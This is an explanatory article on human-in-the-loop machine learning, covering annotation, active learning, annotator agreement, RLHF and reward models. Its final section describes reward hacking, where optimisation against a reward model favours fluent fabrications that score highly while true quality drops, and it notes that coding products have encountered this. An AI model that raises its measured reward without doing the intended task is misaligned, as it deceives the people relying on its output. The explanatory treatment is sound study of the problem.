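# Human-in-the-loop machine learning: how people annotate, correct and evaluate models throughout development

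## What people do while a model is built and maintained

In human-in-the-loop machine learning, people repeatedly label data, correct outputs, compare answers and test versions of a model, and the results go into the next round of training. A machine-learning model is a program that gets its behaviour from examples instead of hand-written rules. During training, an algorithm adjusts numbers inside the model, called weights, until its outputs are close to the ones people want. People have to supply those outputs, look at what the model gets wrong and decide what to change.

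Wu, Xiao and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Human-in-the-Loop for Machine Learning*, say the aim of human-in-the-loop machine learning is to build an accurate model at minimum cost, using human knowledge where data are scarce. They also cite an estimate that data scientists spend about 80% of their time processing data. Xing, Beaucamp and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding How Humans Inject Knowledge into Machine Learning Workflows through Visual Analytics*, describe development as a process in which people repeatedly revise the data, the features (the measured properties a model works from), the model and the tests in response to earlier results.

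### An email classifier through one full cycle

Yahoo Mail uses a classifier, a model that puts each input into one of a fixed set of categories, to separate personal messages from those that shops, airlines and social networks send in bulk. In *Classifying Emails into Human vs Machine Category*, Kang, Shang and Langlois (2021) describe how they replaced the company's old classifier, and their account covers most of the development cycle.

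Annotation starts with a codebook, the written rules that tell annotators which label applies when. An annotator is a person or model that attaches labels, scores or comments to data, and a label is the answer attached to an example. Annotators often cannot know whether a person or a machine sent a message, so Yahoo's rule for labelling mail "human" or "machine" went by content. A message counts as human if it passes within a small group of people who know one another, so a friend's party invitation is human even when a website delivers it. Rules like this are seldom right the first time. *Guidelines for the Creation of an Annotated Corpus* (2026) recommends several trial rounds, in which experts label a sample and rewrite whatever proved ambiguous. It also recommends an "I don't know" label, so that nobody has to force a doubtful case into the wrong category. This advice matters for Yahoo's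 mail, because 28% of a random sample fell into an "unknown" category.

Annotators then label a first batch of data. At least two annotators judged every message in Yahoo's test data, and another settled disagreements. Working in batches lets a team correct the codebook at set points, though *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* (2023) warns that a large change to the rules may require relabelling earlier batches.

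Hand labels were scarce because very few users had agreed to let anyone read their mail. For training, Kang and colleagues relied on labels that earlier Yahoo researchers had given to about 200,000 senders, and on another million senders that the old classifier had marked as human with high confidence. Labels borrowed from another project follow that project's definitions. *A Hybrid, Multi-Layered Pipeline for Phishing and Threat Classification* (2026), which sorts mail into legitimate, spam and phishing, reuses seven old spam collections after correcting their labels. In those collections "positive" meant spam, so importing the labels unchanged would have taught the model to treat every advertisement as phishing.

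New human labels need checking too. In *Nebulon Enterprise Simulated Threats for Phishing Research (NEST-Phish)* (2026), participants classified emails whose true categories the researchers knew. They were right 82.1% of the time, but labeled 25.3% of the phishing emails legitimate. If a filter were trained on one such label per email, about a quarter of its phishing examples would be mislabeled. A second annotator helps catch these errors, except when both annotators mistake the same phishing email for a legitimate one.

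Next the team trains the model and tests it on an evaluation set, which is made up of examples kept out of training. They measure precision, the share of messages the classifier calls personal that really are personal, and recall, the share of all personal messages that it finds. Personal mail made up only 3–5% of Yahoo's traffic, so a random test sample of 4,000 messages would have held 120 to 200 personal ones, too few for a stable estimate. Kang and colleagues therefore drew extra messages from those a model had already flagged as personal, then weighted the results to correct for the uneven sampling. For example, if annotators check one in ten of the flagged messages and one in a hundred of the rest, each personal message found among the rest must count ten times as much as one found among the flagged messages.

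The team read the old classifier's errors before making much of the improvement. They noticed that many of the personal messages it had missed opened with the recipient's name, as in "Dear Anna", so they relabelled the training messages by whether they opened this way and trained a small model to recognise such openings. They also used people's behaviour, known as implicit feedback, to identify personal messages. Of messages that people opened and did not delete, 27% were personal, compared with 5% of a random sample. After the team removed every sender whose mail people also deleted unopened, the share rose to 75%. That was good enough to use as a label, so millions of clicks became training data without anyone deliberately annotating messages.

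People also labelled more mail by hand, this time hard cases chosen through active learning, in which the model selects the examples that people label next. These cases were used only for training, because a test made of hard cases would be a poor measure of how the model handles ordinary mail.

The retrained classifier raised recall from 70.5% to 78.8% and precision from 94.7% to 96.0%, so it missed 28% fewer personal messages than the old one. A new model trained on message text alone had about the same recall as the old one and slightly higher precision. It is less clear how much of the improvement came from the human signals, because most of it came after the team added the sender's details, the salutations and the clicks together. Yahoo released the full version.

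A model usually gets worse after release if it isn't updated. *A Classifier That Teaches Itself* (2026), which deals with business documents, lists the usual causes as shifts in the mix of documents, new kinds of documents, and changes in scanning software. Retraining helps, but a new version can be better on average and worse on the cases that matter most. For example, if a mail filter's new version sorts fifty more newsletters correctly but lets twenty more phishing emails through, its total score still rises by thirty. The paper's solution is a fixed set of tests that every new version must pass before it replaces the old one.

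*Context-Aware Web Attack Detection in Open-Source SIEM Systems* (2026) describes a system that detects attacks on websites and retrains when its accuracy drops. Security analysts add or correct labels as they work. Each day the system computes its accuracy, averaged over the classes so that rare attacks count as much as common traffic. If the result falls below 90%, the system trains new models and puts them into service. The daily check uses the same store of labels as the retraining, which is a weakness because a new model will score well on examples it has just trained on, even if it detects new attacks poorly.

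### Who chooses the examples

In Yahoo's cycle, sometimes the system chose what people should label and sometimes the engineers did. *Human-in-the-loop machine learning* (Mosqueira-Rey, Hernández-Pereira and colleagues, 2022) sorts the field by who has this control.

In active learning, the system chooses which examples the annotator labels. The basic methods date from the early 1990s, according to *Correction as Annotation* (2026). One selects the example on which the model is least certain, and the other trains several models and selects examples on which they disagree. When active learning works, it reduces the number of labels needed, but it can miss examples that the model gets wrong with high confidence. For instance, a new fraud that the model confidently classifies as an ordinary invoice would not be flagged as uncertain.

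In interactive machine learning, the user and the model share control. Dudley and Kristensson (2018), in *A Review of User Interface Design for Interactive Machine Learning*, describe a "set-and-check" loop in which the user gives a little input, the model updates, and the user looks at the change before giving more. One of their examples is ReGroup, a tool for building contact groups on a social network. Each time the user adds a friend, the program reorders the list of suggestions, treating the added friend as a positive example and the people the user skipped as negative ones. The second inference is unreliable because a user may skip someone by oversight, and Dudley and Kristensson warn that leaving an example out does not make it a counterexample. Users are also inconsistent, and their idea of the category can change while they work.

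In machine teaching, the expert chooses the training examples. A security analyst who has seen a new kind of invoice fraud can collect or write twenty examples and add them to the training data the same day, along with legitimate invoices that resemble them. This supplies cases that active learning misses, but it depends on what the expert happens to know and think of.

Most projects combine the three. *A Review on Human–AI Interaction in Machine Learning* (Maadi, Akbarzadeh Khorshidi and Aickelin, 2021) treats human-in-the-loop machine learning as the broader term because it covers data preparation and every later stage, while interactive machine learning focuses on training and refining the model.

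### From painted images to language models

Interactive machine learning dates from 2001, when Ware and colleagues had domain experts construct classifiers themselves. Maadi and colleagues call this the first attempt to involve people in machine learning, but that leaves out active-learning work from a decade earlier. The best-known early interactive tool was Crayons, from 2003. A user painted over part of a photograph to show what a hand or a face looked like, the program coloured in the rest according to its current guess, and the user painted again where it was wrong.

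Crowdsourcing made very large labelled collections affordable. After Amazon opened its Mechanical Turk marketplace in 2005, researchers could pay thousands of strangers to do small tasks. These workers also cleaned data and evaluated finished models, but they mostly labelled items one at a time, following a codebook someone else had written.

That arrangement suits tasks with a short list of possible answers, but a large language model produces open-ended text. Such a model is a neural network (layers of simple connected units) that developers first train to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of writing. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls this stage pre-training; it takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The resulting model can continue any text but does not reliably do what a user asks, because continuing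 a web page and following an instruction are different tasks. Developers then fine-tune the model, training it further on a smaller, chosen set of data, so that it follows instructions more reliably. Much of the human work goes into this stage.

InstructGPT, which OpenAI built in 2022 on its language model GPT-3, became the template for training language models with human feedback. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, hired about 40 contractors after a screening test. First the contractors wrote good answers to about 13,000 prompts (a prompt is the text a user gives the model), and the developers fine-tuned GPT-3 to imitate those answers. Then, for about 33,000 prompts, the contractors ranked between four and nine of the model's outputs from best to worst. Ranking yields a lot of information for little effort, since putting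 nine outputs in order gives 36 preference comparisons (judgments that one of two outputs is better).

The rankings were used to train a second model, called a reward model, which gives an answer to a prompt a score meant to predict what the contractors would prefer. The last step was reinforcement learning, in which a model produces outputs, each output is scored, and the model is adjusted to make high-scoring outputs more likely. That step used 31,000 prompts and no new human labels, because the reward model scored the outputs. This combination is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. Researchers had developed it some years earlier for simulated robots and Atari games, and then for summarising text.

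The contractors preferred the outputs of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (weights) to those of the original GPT-3, which has 175 billion. When the two models were the same size, they preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time. On tasks where an answer should use only the supplied text, InstructGPT made things up in 21% of cases, compared with 41% for GPT-3. Because these contractors came from the pool that had produced the training data, Ouyang and colleagues also asked contractors who had produced none, and this second group preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate. The contractors agreed with one another only about 73% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that the resulting model reflects the stated preferences of a particular group of people, not any broader "human values".

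Most of the prompts came from customers trying earlier versions of InstructGPT on OpenAI's website, where OpenAI repeatedly notified them that their data might be used for training. The contractors had to write prompts for the first version, but after that they came from use of the product, which anticipated later practice.

People have since taken on more kinds of tasks. In mathematics and programming, a system can often reward answers that a checking program confirms, and people write the problems and the checks. Where no program can check the answers, people may write scoring criteria for other people or for a model grader, a language model that scores or compares outputs in place of a person. Labelling often starts from a machine's draft. In *CALICO* (2026), a language model first applies the codebook, and experts comment in ordinary words on its recurring mistakes. The system condenses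 these comments into a proposed change to the model's instructions, which takes effect only if a person approves it. According to the safety report, artificially generated data are making fine-tuning less labour-intensive, but it still requires a lot of labour.

| Task | What people do | What it yields |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting and cleaning data | Choose sources; remove duplicates, harmful material and private details | Raw training data |
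| Labelling | Write the codebook and apply it to examples | Labelled examples for training and testing |
| Writing model answers | Show how a good response to a prompt looks | Examples to imitate in fine-tuning |
| Comparing outputs | Pick or rank the better of several answers | Data for a reward model |
| Writing scoring criteria | State what a good answer must contain or avoid | A standard for human or model graders |
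| Correcting | Change a wrong label, draft or action | New training examples taken from real errors |
| Adversarial testing | Try on purpose to make the model fail or misbehave | Known weaknesses and new test cases |
| Deciding on release | Weigh test results against the harm that errors would do | A new version, or another round of work |

### Two meanings of "in the loop"

Laws and company policies usually use "human in the loop" in a different sense, to mean a person who reviews individual decisions made by a finished system, such as a doctor who confirms a diagnosis or an official who signs off a benefits ruling. This person may change the outcome of a case, but the model stays the same.

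In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) distinguish this kind of review from learning loops, where feedback alters the model, and point out that learning loops "are not designed to provide oversight". For example, paying annotators to improve a loan model does not help an applicant whom the improved model wrongly refuses. A clerk can overturn that refusal, but this helps later applicants only if somebody records the reversal and trains the model on it.

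Specialists do not use the term "human-in-the-loop" consistently. *Society-in-the-Loop* (2017) applied it to data labelling, interactive machine learning and expert supervision of weapons. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) uses a stricter definition, in which a person is "in" the loop if the process cannot produce an output without them and "on" the loop if they can stop or override an output that would otherwise go ahead.

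This section covers human feedback that changes a model. It discusses the review of single decisions only where that affects whether people can check a model's work at all, though the two are getting harder to separate. A mail user who moves an invoice out of the spam folder corrects one decision, but also labels an example if the provider trains on that correction. *Agent-in-the-Loop* (2025) describes a customer-support system that combines the two. Staff decide whether to adopt a reply drafted by a model and give their reasons, and both the decision and the reasons are used to improve the model.

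In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) trace the phrase "human in the loop" to aviation, autonomous weapons and machine learning. They argue that its three meanings now combine in AI agents, which are programs built on language models that carry out multi-step tasks. An agent's user has to prevent harm and authorise actions, and may also be producing training data. If tired users approve whatever appears, their approvals could train the next version to produce careless work.

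### The kinds of evidence

Several kinds of evidence, some stronger than others, bear on whether this labour is worthwhile and which parts of it are. Theoretical analysis can show what a model could learn from labels, corrections or preferences under certain assumptions, such as that annotators make errors independently of one another. It can also show that a method must fail under stated conditions, but not that real annotators meet those conditions.

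Controlled experiments change one thing and keep everything else the same. Ouyang and colleagues came close to this when they compared models of the same design with and without fine-tuning on human data. The difference in preference can reasonably be attributed to that fine-tuning, at least for those prompts and judges. Case reports such as Yahoo's benefit from real traffic and real stakes, but several things usually change at once, and teams seldom publish their failed projects.

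Companies' own records, such as privacy notices and engineering posts, show that a practice exists and sometimes how large it is, but they rarely include a comparison. Audits of finished models and tests can reveal errors that everyone had built on, but may not show how the errors got there. Surveys and interviews with annotators are the best sources on what the work is like and on the shortcuts they take when the codebook is bad or they are paid by the item. Annotators' reports about their own accuracy need a separate check.

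## Theory: what labels, corrections and preferences can teach a model

Some questions about human feedback have mathematical answers, such as how many annotators should judge each example, or how much labeling a team saves by choosing its examples carefully. The answers depend on assumptions about people, mainly how often they are right and whether they make the same mistakes. Small changes in these assumptions can greatly change the answers.

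### Measuring agreement

A team can check whether annotators who work separately give the same answers, but it usually has nothing closer to the truth than the labels themselves to check them against. The simplest measure of agreement is the share of examples on which two annotators give the same answer, but this share can be high even if neither looks at the examples. If two people each answer "no" at random 90% of the time and "yes" otherwise, both will say "no" on about 81% of the examples and "yes" on about 1%, so they will agree on about 82%.

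Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for this:

κ = (A − E) / (1 − E)

A is the proportion of items on which the annotators agreed, and E is the proportion expected if each had assigned labels at random at their usual rates. Kappa is 1 when they always agree and 0 when they agree only as often as expected by chance.

Suppose two annotators check 100 emails for phishing, and each labels 10 as phishing and 90 as legitimate. They agree on 5 phishing emails and 85 legitimate ones. Raw agreement is 90%, but the agreement expected by chance, E, is 0.82, so kappa is 0.08 / 0.18, or only 0.44. The low kappa is a useful warning because the annotators agreed on only 5 of the 15 emails that at least one of them labeled as phishing.

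Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / expected disagreement)

The expected disagreement is how often two labels drawn at random from the pool of all labels would differ. In the phishing example, the pool holds 20 "phishing" labels and 180 "legitimate" ones, so two random draws differ 18.1% of the time. Alpha is therefore 1 − 0.10 / 0.181, or 0.45. Menzner and Leidner (2026) explain in *Multi-Label Agreement* that alpha works with any number of annotators and with missing labels. Researchers can also weight disagreements by how serious they are, so that one star against five can count for more than four against five.

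Kappa and alpha are nearly equal in that example because the two annotators used the labels equally often. If one annotator labels 60 of 100 emails phishing, the other labels 30, and they agree on 60 emails, kappa is 0.26 and alpha is 0.20. Cohen's formula calculates chance agreement from each annotator's own label rates, so the expected agreement is lower when those rates differ. Alpha counts the difference in rates as part of the disagreement, which makes more sense if the team wants its annotators to be interchangeable.

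Both coefficients become hard to interpret when nearly all the labels are the same. *Divergent Recommendations, Convergent Diagnoses* (2026) compares the stages at which OpenAI's and Anthropic's models failed in 7,763 product-recommendation cases. The stages matched in 95.1% of cases, but about 96% of each company's failures fell into a single stage, so chance alone would have produced 93.0% agreement, and kappa was 0.29. In *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), two sets of ratings for the form of legal summaries matched exactly 78.6% of the time and never differed by more than one point, yet kappa was −0.11. When ratings vary so little, a few disagreements can push kappa below zero.

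Some researchers switch to coefficients that give higher values in these cases. For two labels, Gwet's AC1 sets expected agreement at 2p(1 − p), where p is the overall share of "yes" labels, and PABAK sets it at 0.5. In the phishing example, AC1 is 0.88 and PABAK is 0.80. But the two people who answered at random and agreed on 82% of examples would score 0.78 on AC1 and 0.64 on PABAK, although their labels contain no information. Menzner and Leidner therefore recommend choosing the main coefficient in advance and reporting the raw agreement and the frequency of each label with it.

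A long list of labels can inflate raw agreement. If annotators disagree about whether a drawing shows a rabbit or a duck, they will still agree that it shows no other animal. Adding horses and camels to the list raises their agreement without making them any better at telling rabbits from ducks.

Researchers often treat data with an alpha of 0.8 or more as reliable and discard data below 0.667, but these cutoffs are only conventions. High agreement doesn't make labels correct, since two annotators can misread the codebook in the same way. Low agreement may mean that the codebook is unclear, the annotators were careless, or reasonable people see the example differently.

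### Majority votes and shared errors

Many teams have several people label each example and keep the most common answer. Suppose three annotators are each right 80% of the time and make their errors independently. All three will be right on 51.2% of the examples and exactly two on another 38.4%, so the majority will be right on 89.6%. This rises to 94.2% with five annotators and 98.0% with nine. In 1785, the Marquis de Condorcet showed more generally that if independent voters choose between two answers and each is right more than half the time, the majority's accuracy approaches 100% as voters are added. If each is right less than half the time, adding voters makes the majority less accurate, so three annotators who are each right 40% of the time produce a majority that is right only 35.2% of the time.

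Adding annotators improves accuracy when their errors fall on different examples, because the others can outvote each mistake. If everyone makes the same mistakes, a hundred annotators are no better than one. Partly shared mistakes are harder to notice. Suppose one email in ten is so convincing that everybody misjudges it, and on the rest each annotator is right 88.9% of the time, independently of the others. Each annotator's overall accuracy is still 80%, so testing them individually would show nothing unusual. But a majority vote reaches only 86.9% with three annotators and 89.0% with five, and it cannot exceed 90% with any number.

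Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured shared errors among nine language models from seven developers. The models judged 1,000 pairs of sentences, deciding whether one followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither, and Kohli took the majority answer of 100 human annotators as correct. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. A standard formula turns this into an effective number of independent votes:

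effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × correlation)

At this correlation, nine models (k = 9) are worth 2.2 independent votes, and even an unlimited number would be worth only about 2.6. The majority vote of the nine models was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. In a simulation where the models kept their individual error rates but made errors independently, the majority was right about 94% of the time. When all nine models agreed, they were wrong in 9.1% of cases, compared with the 0.02% expected if their errors were independent.

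Kohli estimates that panels of people are worth between 4.0 and 5.8 votes on the same kinds of task. The estimate treats annotators as interchangeable, drawing ten human answers per item from the pooled answers. The comparison also favours people because the answer key is the human majority's answer, so a mistake that most of the 100 annotators made would count as correct.

A model can average out random labeling errors across similar examples, even without annotators voting on each one. If annotators mislabel 20% of emails at random, the correct label for each kind of email will still be the more common one in the training data. The difference in how often two kinds of email get a particular label shrinks to 60% of its true size (1 − 2 × 0.2), so a learner needs about 1/0.6², or 2.8, times as many examples to detect it equally well. With 40% of labels wrong, it needs 25 times as many. Random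 errors therefore mostly add the expense of labeling more examples, although *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (Ibrahim, Traganitis and colleagues, 2024) warns that neural networks may fit the noise and then do worse on new examples.

Systematic errors in labels can teach a model the wrong rule, which more labels of the same kind would reinforce. If the phishing emails that participants missed in the experiment described earlier were mostly the convincing ones, a filter trained on their labels would learn to classify convincing phishing as legitimate.

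### Estimating each annotator's reliability

An ordinary majority vote gives careful and careless annotators equal weight. In 1979 the statisticians Dawid and Skene published a method for estimating each annotator's reliability without an answer key. According to *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019), they wanted to recover patients' true responses from recorded answers. Their method has since become a standard way to combine labels from crowds.

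The difficulty is circular. Someone who knew the true labels could count each annotator's errors, and someone who knew how often each annotator errs could work out the most likely true labels. The Dawid–Skene algorithm guesses one and uses it to improve the other:

1. Make a first guess at the true label of every example, usually by majority vote.
2. Treating these guesses as true, estimate how common each label is. For each annotator, also estimate how often they give each possible answer when the true label is, say, "phishing". The resulting table is the annotator's confusion matrix.
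3. For each example, compute the probability of every possible true label. Multiply how common the label is by the probability that each annotator would give the answer they gave if that label were true, then scale the results so that they add up to 1.
4. Return to step 2, using these probabilities in place of the first guesses, and continue until the estimates stop changing.

For example, suppose 20% of emails are phishing. Anna labels 90% of phishing emails correctly and mislabels 2% of legitimate ones. Ben and Carla each label 60% of phishing emails correctly and mislabel 10% of legitimate ones. Anna labels a message phishing, while Ben and Carla label it legitimate. If it is phishing, the product in step 3 is 0.2 × 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.0288. If it is legitimate, the product is 0.8 × 0.02 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.0130. The probability that the message is phishing is therefore 0.0288 / (0.0288 +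 0.0130) = 69%, although two of the three annotators labelled it legitimate. When the algorithm returns to step 2, the message counts as 0.69 of a phishing email that Ben missed and 0.31 of a legitimate one that he labelled correctly.

If two labels are equally common and each annotator is equally accurate on both, the method reduces to a weighted vote. An annotator who is right with probability p gets a weight of log(p / (1 − p)), which is 2.2 for 90% accuracy and 0.85 for 70%. One annotator with 90% accuracy therefore outvotes two with 70% accuracy, but not three.

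The algorithm improves its estimates every round, but Ibrahim and colleagues point out that it may settle on a solution that is only locally best, so a good first guess matters. *Minimax Optimal Convergence Rates for Estimating Ground Truth from Crowdsourced Labels* (2013) proves how quickly the error shrinks for one version of the algorithm, and also describes pitfalls that majority voting avoids. One practical problem is that each annotator needs a separate confusion matrix. With ten possible labels, each matrix has 100 entries, which can't be estimated well if the annotator has labelled only 50 examples.

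With only two annotators, the method needs outside information. If they label emails as phishing or not, their answers can form four combinations, which supply three independent proportions. The model has five unknowns (how common phishing is, and two error rates for each annotator), so different sets of error rates fit the data equally well. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) uses the method with two annotators, both language models, and starts it from 400 human labels. It then runs until the fit improves by less than one millionth, or for 100 rounds. In a case like this, the results depend heavily on the human labels and the other starting assumptions.

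A more serious limitation is that the method assumes annotators' errors are independent given the true label. It treats agreement as a sign of reliability, so annotators who share a mistake raise one another's estimated accuracy. When Kohli applied it to the nine language models, accuracy on the sentence task fell from 72.0% to 70.7%. The same weakness could affect products that learn from corrections. *SURF* (2020) applies the Dawid–Skene method to the labels that a classifier's users report back, and counts the classifier as one more user. But users have already seen the classifier's label when they respond. If they tend to leave its mistakes uncorrected, and the system records an unchanged label as agreement, the algorithm will treat those mistakes as independently confirmed.

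### Choosing which examples to label

*From Selection to Generation* (Xia, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual loop of active learning. A team trains a first model on a few labelled examples, and the model scores a large pool of unlabelled ones by how useful their labels would be. Annotators label the highest-scoring examples, the team retrains the model, and the loop repeats until the money runs out or the model stops improving.

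Uncertainty sampling scores examples by how unsure the model is, and there are three common ways to compute the score. Least confidence uses the probability of the most likely label, margin sampling uses the gap between the two most likely labels, and entropy measures how widely the probability is spread over all the labels. The three methods always rank examples in the same order when there are two labels, but may not when there are more. For example, if a model gives three categories probabilities of 50%, 45% and 5% for one email, and 40%, 30% and 30% for another, margin sampling selects the first email, while least confidence and entropy select the second.

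Choosing which examples to label can greatly reduce the number of labels a model needs. Suppose a company reviews every invoice above a certain amount, and a model has to learn that limit from invoices that a manager labels "review" or "don't review". The company has thousands of unlabelled invoices, sorted by amount. The model is most uncertain about the middle invoice, so the manager labels that one first. If the label is "review", the limit is below that amount, and the manager next labels the invoice in the middle of the lower half. Each label halves the remaining range. After seven labels, the range contains only 1/128 of the invoices, so the model will misclassify fewer than 1% of them.

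When invoices are chosen at random for labeling, the model learns little until one happens to fall close to the limit. Each invoice has a 1% chance of being among the 1% just above the limit, so finding one takes about 100 labels on average, and about 300 for a 95% chance. In general, random sampling needs on the order of 1/ε labels to reduce the error to a fraction ε, while this kind of search needs about log₂(1/ε). For an error of 0.1%, random sampling needs roughly 1,000 labels and the search needs roughly 10.

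Even with perfect labels, active learning can't reduce the number of labels this much for some other problems. If the company reviews only invoices between two limits, and 1% of invoices fall in that range, every answer will be "don't review" until the manager happens to label one of them. Until then, active learning has no range to halve, so it also needs about 100 labels to get started. After that it can find the two limits quickly.

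Query by committee, the other basic method, needs a measure of how far several models disagree, and a common one is vote entropy. He, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree*, used it with six language models to decide which remarks from tutoring sessions human experts should look at. Their formula is:

disagreement = −Σ p log₂ p / log₂ n

Here p is the share of models that chose a particular label, the sum runs over all the labels, and n is the number of models. The score is 0 when all the models agree and 1 when every model gives a different label. If six models split 3–3, the sum is 1 and log₂ 6 is 2.58, so the score is 0.39. A 5–1 split scores 0.25, and a 2–2–2 split scores 0.61. In a task with only two labels, the score for six models can't exceed 0.39, so a team that sent experts every case above 0.5 would not send them any cases.

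A committee also can't find the mistakes that all its members share. On 29 of Kohli's 1,000 sentence pairs, all nine models gave the same wrong answer. Vote entropy would rate those pairs as the least useful to label.

#### Why the savings shrink

The search for the invoice limit relies on every answer being right, since one wrong answer permanently sends it into the wrong half. If the manager is right 90% of the time, the probability that all seven answers are right is only 48%. Asking five people about each invoice and taking the majority answer raises this to 94%, but it requires 35 labels and works only if the five err independently. The real error rate is also likely to be higher than 10%, because active learning picks borderline cases, which are also the hardest for people.

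Noise limits how much active learning can reduce the number of labels a team needs. Suppose even the best rule available to the model would disagree with the labels on a fraction ν of examples, and the team wants a model whose error rate is within ε of that rule's. Leaving out constants, random sampling needs about ν/ε² labels, and no active method can guarantee success with fewer than about (ν/ε)². If ν is 10% and ε is 1%, these come to 1,000 and 100 labels. With ν at 10%, active learning can reduce the number of labels by at most a factor of roughly ten, however small ε is. Without noise, the advantage keeps growing as ε shrinks.

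Sampling bias can cause more damage than noise. Suppose the company also wants to review small invoices from a group of new suppliers. These make up 5% of all invoices. The model selects only invoices near the limit for labelling, so it gets no labelled examples from this group and keeps passing all of them with high confidence, however many labels people add near the limit. A random sample of 100 invoices would contain about five from the group, enough for someone to notice the problem, so many teams choose part of each batch at random.

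### Corrections in situations the model creates

When a model drives a car or carries out a long computer task, each action changes the situation it faces next, whereas labeling an email doesn't affect which email arrives next. A model trained to copy an expert is trained only on situations that the expert got into. A good driver stays in the middle of the lane, so recordings of good driving contain few examples of how to steer back from the edge of the road.

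Small errors can therefore build up. Suppose a model makes a mistake on 1% of steps while it stays where the expert would have been, and gets every step wrong once it has strayed. It averages 0.53 wrong steps over 10 steps, 1.97 over 20, which is almost four times as many, and 37 over 100. For short tasks, the total grows roughly with the square of the length, because a longer task has more steps where the model can first go wrong and more steps left after it does. If the model recovered immediately from each mistake, it would average one wrong step in 100.

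Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, proposed a way to prevent this, called DAgger (short for "dataset aggregation"). The model first learns from the expert's demonstrations. It then attempts the task, and the system records every situation that comes up. The expert may take some of the actions in the early rounds. Afterward, the expert labels each recorded situation with the right action. The developers add these labeled situations to the earlier examples, retrain the model on the whole collection, and repeat the process. At the end, they keep the version that does best in testing.

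DAgger adds what is now called on-policy data, meaning data produced by the same version of the model being trained. If a driving model drifts towards the edge of the road, the next round of training includes examples of steering back.

Their theorem limits the extra penalty from using the model in place of the expert. For plain imitation, the limit is T² × ε, where T is the number of steps and ε is the model's error rate in situations the expert encounters. For DAgger, it is roughly u × T × ε, where u is the most that one wrong step can add to the total penalty if the expert takes over afterwards. If u stays small as tasks get longer, this limit grows only in proportion to T.

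This result depends on several assumptions. The expert must be able to give the right action in any situation the model reaches, including ones no competent person would get into. There must also be a single model that does well on all the collected situations. The ε in the DAgger formula is that model's error rate, which may be higher than the error rate on the expert's demonstrations because the collection contains harder cases. Finally, the training method's average performance over the rounds must approach that of the best fixed model.

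Above all, mistakes must be recoverable. If an agent deletes a company's only copy of a database in its second step, no later action can restore it. In such a task, u may be as large as T, which makes the limit quadratic again. Collecting the corrections also requires letting the model make mistakes, which is acceptable in a simulator but not on a motorway or in a company's live accounts.

The argument also applies to language models, which write text piece by piece, continuing from their own earlier text. A model trained only on human-written answers gets little practice at continuing from its own clumsy sentences. Correcting the model's drafts addresses this better than collecting more perfect answers, but most corrections contain less information than DAgger requires. A user who rewrites a bad report supplies a good final version but doesn't mark where the draft first went wrong or show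 what the model should have written at that point.

### Turning preferences into scores

A reward model usually turns preference comparisons into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, which statisticians have used since 1952 to rank competitors by the results of their contests. If answers A and B have scores r(A) and r(B), then:

probability that A is preferred = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

When the scores are equal, each answer has a 50% chance of being preferred. A gap of 1 means a 73% chance for the higher-scoring answer, a gap of 2 means 88%, and a gap of 3 means 95%. These chances depend only on the gap, so adding 10 to both scores doesn't change them. Comparing answers to one question therefore can't show whether those answers are better than the answers to another.

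To train the reward model, developers show it pairs of answers and adjust its weights to make this loss as small as possible:

loss = −log(probability given to the answer that the annotator preferred)

If the reward model scores the preferred answer 1 point higher than the other, the loss is 0.31. If it scores that answer 1 point lower, the loss is 1.31, and training more strongly raises the preferred answer's score relative to the other. Disagreement among annotators helps determine how large the gap should be. If 73% of them prefer A, the loss is smallest when A scores 1 point higher. If all of them prefer A, the loss keeps falling as the gap widens, so a few unanimous comparisons can make a reward model far too confident.

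The 73% in this formula is the share of people who prefer one answer, while the 73% agreement among the contractors who ranked InstructGPT's outputs is the chance that two people choose the same answer. If every pair of answers had the same gap, 73% agreement would require about 84% of people to prefer the better one, a gap of 1.65.

The Bradley–Terry model also assumes that one score per answer is enough to describe people's preferences. Suppose a third of annotators rank three answers A, B, C, another third rank them B, C, A, and the rest rank them C, A, B. Then two thirds prefer A to B, two thirds B to C, and two thirds C to A. No set of scores can represent this cycle. The reward model fits these preferences best by giving all three answers the same score, which predicts 50% for every pair even though each comparison has a clear winner.

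Differences between groups of people can disappear in a similar way. If 60% of users want short answers and 40% want long ones, the reward model scores short answers 0.4 points higher. This is a fair summary of the comparisons, but a model trained to get the highest score will write short answers for everyone. Collecting more comparisons from the same users would measure the 60–40 split more precisely but wouldn't change this result.

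### Why too much optimisation lowers quality

A reward model is accurate mainly on the kinds of answers people have compared. Training then searches a much larger set of possible answers for the highest scores, and some answers score highly only because the reward model is wrong about them.

A small example shows how this can reverse the gains. Suppose a language model's ordinary answers vary evenly in quality between 0 and 1, and the reward model scores them all correctly. One answer in 1,000 is a fluent fabrication with a true quality of 0, which the reward model mistakenly scores at 2. The system writes a number of answers and delivers the one with the highest score:

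| Answers written | Average score of the chosen answer | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| 31 | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| 100 | 1.09 | 0.90 |
| 1,000 | 1.63 | 0.37 |

At first, picking the best of several ordinary answers improves quality. But as the system writes more answers, at least one is more likely to be a fabrication, and a fabrication always gets the highest score. True quality peaks at 31 answers and then falls sharply, while the score keeps improving. Someone who saw only the scores would have no reason to stop. This is a form of reward hacking, which means raising the measured reward without doing what the reward was meant to measure. Companies that train coding products on their users' behaviour have encountered it.

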